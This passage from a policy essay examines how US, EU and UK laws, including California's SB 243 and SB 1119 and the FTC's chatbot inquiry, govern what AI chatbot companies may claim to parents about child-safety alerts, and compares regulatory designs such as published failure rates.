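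The other case did not concern children's safety, but together the two cases show how much the penalty depends on what a jury counts. The child-safety jury counted teenagers who would have stayed away if they had been better informed, and Meta owed $375 million. Had it counted every teenage user, as the state wanted, Meta would have owed more than five times as much for the same conduct. This makes it hard for a company to predict the penalty for exaggerating a safeguard. The uncertainty may make companies more cautious than a fixed fine would, but it may also lead them to say nothing about safeguards that parents would benefit from knowing about.

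More than 40 state attorneys general have sued Meta over harm to young people. California and other states are suing in federal court, accusing Meta of designing harmful features and misleading the public about what it knew. Meta said in July that the states' demands would total more than $1.4 trillion, according to Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026). On 10 August a federal appeals court rejected arguments by Meta and TikTok that Section 230 made them immune from such lawsuits, and the states' trial began the following week (Thayer, *AFPI Responds to Court Proceedings in Meta Cases in NM and CA*, 2026).

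That ruling doesn't bind New Mexico's courts. But Biedscheid applied a Section 230 test that the New Mexico Court of Appeals had borrowed from the same federal court, so Meta will probably find it harder to win its own appeal with that defence.

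## Rules for what AI companies may say about safety

New Mexico punished Meta for statements it had already made. Some legislatures are also setting rules in advance for chatbots that children use. Most of these rules cover how a chatbot behaves, and few cover what the company tells parents about its safeguards. The table compares the main rules as of December 2026.

| Rule | Status | What the company must say | What it must prove | What it must stop saying |
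|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | That companion chatbots may not suit some minors; how it handles suicidal users | Nothing | Nothing about safeguards |
| California SB 1119 | Signed September 2026; most duties start July 2027 | How it protects children; that parental controls exist | That it follows the law, to an auditor, by 2029 | Anything inaccurate in its published safety policy |
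| FTC chatbot inquiry | Open since September 2025; report expected in 2027 | Nothing to the public | Nothing, but it must hand over its claims and tests | Nothing |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) | In force | What consumers need to know to decide | That factual claims are accurate, if challenged | Anything likely to mislead consumers into a decision |
| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Consumer rules in force since April 2025 | As in the EU | As in the EU | As in the EU |

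### California's two laws

SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) requires companies to tell users that these chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". The law firm ZwillGen notes that adults must see the notice too, and that the law doesn't specify its form or timing.

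This notice gives parents no information about whether parental alerts work. Some may even assume that "some minors" means children without a teen mode. The notice might prompt more caution in parents who had never thought about chatbots, but it gives parents who trust the alerts no reason to trust them less.

From July 2027, companies must also tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year, and the office will publish the figures. A company that reports 50,000 referrals may have referred nearly every user in crisis or only one in ten. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Assembly analysis, would also have required companies to report how many times they detected suicidal thoughts, although that count would leave out any the software missed. That version also required independent audits with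 a free public summary. Legislators replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some supporters as a result, according to a later California Legislature analysis.

Audits returned in SB 1119, also called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that lets children use its companion chatbot must publish a child safety policy and keep it accurate. The policy must describe how the company tries to prevent harm and how the chatbot responds to harm it detects. But the law requires only a "high-level description", so a company can say that it sends alerts without disclosing what share of emergencies trigger one.

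SB 1119 also requires companies to "actively promote parental controls" through reminders, updates and tutorials. This should get more families to link accounts, but the state is ordering companies to advertise a safeguard without clearly requiring them to mention what it misses.

If a company decides that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. A company can therefore meet this requirement without ever alerting a parent. If it learns from a child's conversations that the child has already seriously self-harmed, it must notify a parent where practicable. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, writes that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.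 Parents who rely on the news may therefore expect more from the law than it requires.

Under one provision, companies must tell children with linked accounts that a parent may hear about signs of danger, and must tell the child when they notify a parent. This would prevent a problem that testers found with ChatGPT, which told at least one of them that it would not contact a parent.

The first audits are due by January 2029, with new ones every two years after that, though companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. Auditors must document the testing that showed how well the company's protections work. The company must post a summary of the results on its website, but the full report stays confidential if the attorney general obtains it. Parents will learn how often alerts fail only if a company or its auditor chooses to include the number in the summary.

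Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a company's safety policy is inaccurate, prosecutors will have to decide which children it affected, much as the New Mexico jury did. A child who is harmed can sue over a failed crisis protocol or missing default settings, but not over an inaccurate safety policy.

SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's special protections for known minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. The deletion has no delayed start date, but the duties that replace those protections begin in July 2027, so California seems to have left a six-month gap starting in January 2027.

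### Other states and Congress

LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that the state's new law bans 12 categories of unsafe chatbot features for minors, such as encouraging self-harm or pretending to be human, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Twelve states had passed chatbot safety laws by July 2026. Bans like New York's change how dangerous the chatbot is, but companies can still describe their alerts and filters as before, subject to ordinary consumer law.

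Politicians can reassure parents too. At the law's signing, Governor Kathy Hochul said minors would no longer have access to chatbots that pretend to be their friends. The law had not yet taken effect, and a policy analyst told LaCasse that its broad wording left it unclear where ordinary responsive conversation ends and banned behaviour begins. Parents might find a governor's description of a law more convincing than an advertisement, but consumer law does not cover such descriptions.

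In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced a bill that would keep children and teenagers off companion chatbots. In June the House passed a package of online safety bills by 267 to 117, but removed a duty of care that senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee then advanced four rival proposals covering addictive design and chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless". In mid-November senators still hoped to attach online safety legislation to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

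Two other Senate bills from the summer emphasise parents. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) reports that the SAFE KIDS Act would set a federal framework for child safety, privacy and "parental empowerment". A bill from Senators Kim and Husted would require parental safeguards, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). If Congress requires more parental controls, companies will have more safeguards to advertise, and parents' knowledge of what those safeguards can do will matter more.

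### The FTC's inquiry

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about their companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. It issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency conduct broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose.

In its *Order to File a Special Report* (2025), the FTC asks each company to describe the placement, prominence and timing of its claims about its product's reliability, risks and parental controls. It also asks for help articles on the same subjects and the results of any tests of measures against harm. The agency could therefore compare a company's advertisements with its help pages and test results, which parents cannot do. But it has promised to report confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymously, so parents may learn that some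 company's alerts fail often without learning which one.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told MLex (2026) that he expected to publish the report "sometime next year", much faster than the usual five years or so. He said the answers would help the agency understand what consumers expect and so judge whether companies' claims are false. He wants to understand the market before bringing cases, and then to apply the existing law on deception instead of inventing new theories for AI. That order is reasonable, although parents will meanwhile rely on claims that nobody has checked.

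The FTC has since confirmed a wider investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The agency declined to give details, so it is unclear whether the investigation covers claims about child safety.

### Europe and Britain

The EU directive covers nearly any claim a business makes to consumers, though it was not written for chatbots. It forbids misleading statements about a product's benefits, risks, expected results and test results. A company can also break the rules by omitting or hiding important information, for example by admitting only on a help page that an alert often fails. Courts and regulators can demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the company can't supply enough.

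Under European law, a practice is generally unlawful only if it is likely to change a "transactional decision", such as whether to buy, keep or pay for a product. A father who lets his daughter open an account because of a false claim about alerts has probably made such a decision. If she already had the account and the claim only leads him to stop reading her chats, it is much less clear that he has. American law is broader, since the FTC considers any conduct regarding a product. But the same claim would usually influence some parents' decisions to sign up, so European regulators could still act against it.

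Britain's 2024 Act replaced regulations based on the EU directive and kept much the same test. The main change is that the Competition and Markets Authority can now decide, without going to court, that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Faster penalties would make false claims riskier, but the Act, like the EU's rules, does not require companies to publish how often a safeguard fails.

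### One claim under four designs

Legislators could regulate safety claims in at least four ways: penalise false claims after they are published, require evidence before they are published, require a standard test with a published failure rate, or require particular wording. Suppose a company advertises that "Parents are notified of dangerous chats", but its alerts catch 40% of them. The table shows what the company might write under each type of rule.

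| Design | The rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Penalties after a false claim | "Parents may be notified of dangerous chats." |
| Evidence before the claim | "We alert parents with linked accounts to many dangerous chats." |
| Standard test with a published failure rate | "In the latest standard test, parents with linked accounts got no alert for 60 of 100 dangerous chats." |
| Required wording | "Parents may be notified of dangerous chats. Alerts can miss emergencies. No alert does not mean your child is safe." |

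If the only risk is a later penalty, a cautious lawyer will add "may" to a company's claim about its safety alerts. The claim is then true whether the alerts catch 90% of dangerous chats or 5%, so parents can't learn much from it. A less cautious company might leave the original claim up until a regulator challenges it.

A rule that requires evidence, like the FTC's substantiation doctrine, would make the company test its alerts before advertising them. If the result were 40%, the company could defend "many" but not "most". Some companies would discover that their alerts were poor and fix them. But the company could still keep the figure private, and a parent may read "many" as 80%.

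A published failure rate gives parents a number to base their supervision on. To produce one, regulators would have to define a dangerous chat and specify how quickly an alert must arrive. They would then write several hundred scripted conversations and run them on accounts the company couldn't recognise, much as the standard for child-resistant lighters uses panels of children. If the safeguard failed in 40% of 100 conversations, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 50%. With 400 conversations, the range narrows to about 35% to 45%.

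Required wording is the easiest rule to introduce because nobody has to test anything. It corrects a parent who thinks alerts never fail, but not one who thinks they fail one time in twenty. The wording is equally true of excellent and useless alert systems, so it gives companies no reason to improve their alerts.

How much harm results depends on how far a parent overestimates a safeguard. In the earlier example, the father's catch rate starts at 60% and falls by four points for every ten points of effectiveness he attributes to a safeguard. If alerts catch 40% of dangerous chats but he believes they catch 90%, 46 of every 100 dangerous chats end in harm. If a general warning lowers his estimate to 70%, 41 end in harm, still slightly worse than the 40 without alerts. If he knows the true rate, 34 do.

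Penalties and rules requiring evidence address whether a safety claim is true, but a true claim can still make parents less vigilant if it leads them to overestimate the safeguard. The materials about the "AutonoDrive" car contained nothing false, yet drivers trusted it too much. Parents can learn how much they overestimate a safeguard only from a published failure rate, and only if they see and understand it.

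An accurate belief doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. If the alerts catch only 20% and the father relaxes by six points instead of four for every ten, 42 episodes end in harm even though he is right about the alerts. This is not lulling in the strict sense, and no rule about claims would prevent it, though a minimum standard for the alerts might.

Regulators could also require companies to test what their advertisements lead parents to believe. A company would show its advertisement to several hundred parents and ask how many of ten dangerous chats would lead to an alert. If the typical answer were eight and the standard test had found four, the company would have to rewrite the advertisement, even if every word was true. SB 1119 already requires companies to test their safety features on representative samples of parents and children every two years, starting by January 2028. Those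 tests check whether people can find and use the features, but adding a question about how often the alerts work would cost very little.

### Whether people respond to warnings and labels

People often ignore warnings, but how often depends on the design. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser security warnings shown to real users. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious or deceptive sites. For warnings about a site's encryption certificate, Chrome users clicked through 70% of the time and Firefox users 33%. Firefox required more clicks to continue, though its users may also have differed from Chrome's.

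Warnings can also change offline behaviour. *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial that randomly assigned 2,149 American smokers to four weeks of packs with either pictures of the harm from smoking or the usual text warnings. Of those who saw pictures, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% of the others. The effect was modest but worthwhile, and these smokers saw the warning every time they reached for a cigarette, whereas a parent might see a notice about alerts only once, when linking accounts.

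California has taken this approach with social media. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Brace for Regulatory Impact as CA Passes New AI Laws* (2025) describes a separate law, AB 56, which requires a tobacco-style warning for users under 18 and sets its frequency and format. Showing the warning to teenagers makes sense when they can respond to the danger themselves. A warning about parental alerts would need to reach the parent, ideally again after several months without an alert.

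A warning can increase trust. *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (Steinhart, Carmon and Trope, 2013) found that warnings made people less keen on a product if they would get it soon, but keener if they had to wait. The paper's explanation is that people remember that the seller was candid and forget the details of the danger. These were small experiments about purchases, so they are weak evidence about supervision. But a parent who reads "alerts can miss emergencies" in September may by March remember mainly that the company seemed honest.

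Published policies reach far fewer people than notices on a screen. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked visitors to 90 software companies' websites for *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014) and found that only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement. Worried parents have more reason to read a child safety policy than shoppers have to read a licence, but most probably don't. Such policies may be more useful to journalists and regulators, who can compare them with what the product does.

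Certification labels are easier to understand than policies, but they can be worse than no label if the certifier is lax. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, compared websites carrying the TRUSTe privacy seal with an independent database of unsafe sites. Certified sites were more than twice as likely as others to be untrustworthy. This was probably because dubious sites had more to gain from looking respectable and the certifier did little to keep them out, rather than because the seal made sites worse.

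A company could similarly advertise that its chatbot had passed an "independent child safety audit" under SB 1119. The statement would be accurate, but parents might think the auditor had found the chatbot safe, when the auditor's main job is to check whether the company follows the law. A seal that required, for example, 90% of test alerts to arrive within an hour would justify more confidence.

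Published scores may also push companies to improve, even if few parents read them. The standard example is Los Angeles, which began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that hospital admissions for food poisoning then fell by 20%. However, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that a large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California just before the grades were introduced, and that nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement. It is therefore plausible, but not well established, that publishing failure rates would improve alerts.

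### Objections

Companies might respond to strict rules by saying less about their safeguards or by building fewer. Saying less would matter little for protections that work without parents' involvement, but alerts work only if a parent knows to link accounts. California partly addresses this by requiring companies to promote parental controls, but companies can still choose to offer a crisis line instead of alerts. A rule requiring companies to publish how often their alerts fail could also penalise those that build them, since one company might have to report an embarrassing 60% failure rate while a competitor with no alerts reported nothing. Regulators could avoid this by making every company publish the share of dangerous test chats that lead to an alert reaching a parent, with companies that send no alerts reporting zero.

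Cost is a more serious concern for small firms. According to a California Assembly analysis of SB 1119, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's duties overly prescriptive, and the American Innovators Network argued that the bill would burden startups disproportionately. But running several hundred scripted chats costs little compared with a full audit, and a regulator could provide the scripts. Larger companies may not mind the rules much, since OpenAI supported the final law.

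Test results also go out of date. A lighter's mechanism stays the same for years, but a chatbot company may change its model every month, so it could release two dozen versions between SB 1119's regular audits. The law requires a new risk assessment before any substantial modification, and a new audit if that assessment shows a greater risk to children. The company does the assessment itself, so it has some control over whether the new audit happens. An automated test could instead run after every update, with the date printed beside the result. Human reviewers would still have to treat test chats like real ones, and the scripts would have to stay secret and change regularly so that the company couldn't tune its software to them.

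In the United States, companies could argue that a required notice violates their right to free speech. That right doesn't protect misleading advertising, so courts would likely uphold penalties for false claims. The Supreme Court held in *Zauderer* (1985) that states can also require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. A dated test result or a sentence saying that alerts can fail should meet that standard more easily than a claim that chatbots harm children's minds, which scientists still dispute.

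A court could block a required safety notice because of its format, even if the wording is acceptable. In 2019 the federal appeals court that covers California blocked a San Francisco rule requiring a health warning to fill a fifth of some advertisements for sugary drinks, partly because a smaller warning might have worked as well. The same court allowed Berkeley to require a short notice for mobile phone buyers about exposure to radio waves. A regulator would be wise to test a small notice on parents first and require a larger one only if the small one fails.

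Rules about claims might also shift blame to parents. After a tragedy, a company could point to the notice and say the parents knew alerts could fail. Tobacco companies gained a similar protection in *Cipollone v. Liggett* (1992), when the Supreme Court ruled that the federal law requiring warnings on cigarettes barred many lawsuits accusing manufacturers of failing to warn smokers adequately. SB 243 and SB 1119 both state that they don't relieve companies of duties under other laws, which should keep them from barring lawsuits in the same way. A jury could still hold the notice against a parent, so a legislature might add that a required notice is no defence when a safeguard fails.

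Better information helps only parents who can act on it. A mother who works nights can't read her son's chats, even if the company clearly publishes how often its safeguards fail. Critics of stricter laws nevertheless want to rely heavily on parents. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) recommends transparency, targeted safeguards and parental controls rather than age verification and blanket bans. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) objects to a federal bill because families differ. Both have a point about bans, but the more a policy relies on parents' judgment, the more those parents need to know how often the controls fail. For children whose parents can't watch them closely, a rule that makes the chatbot itself safer will help more than any rule about advertising.
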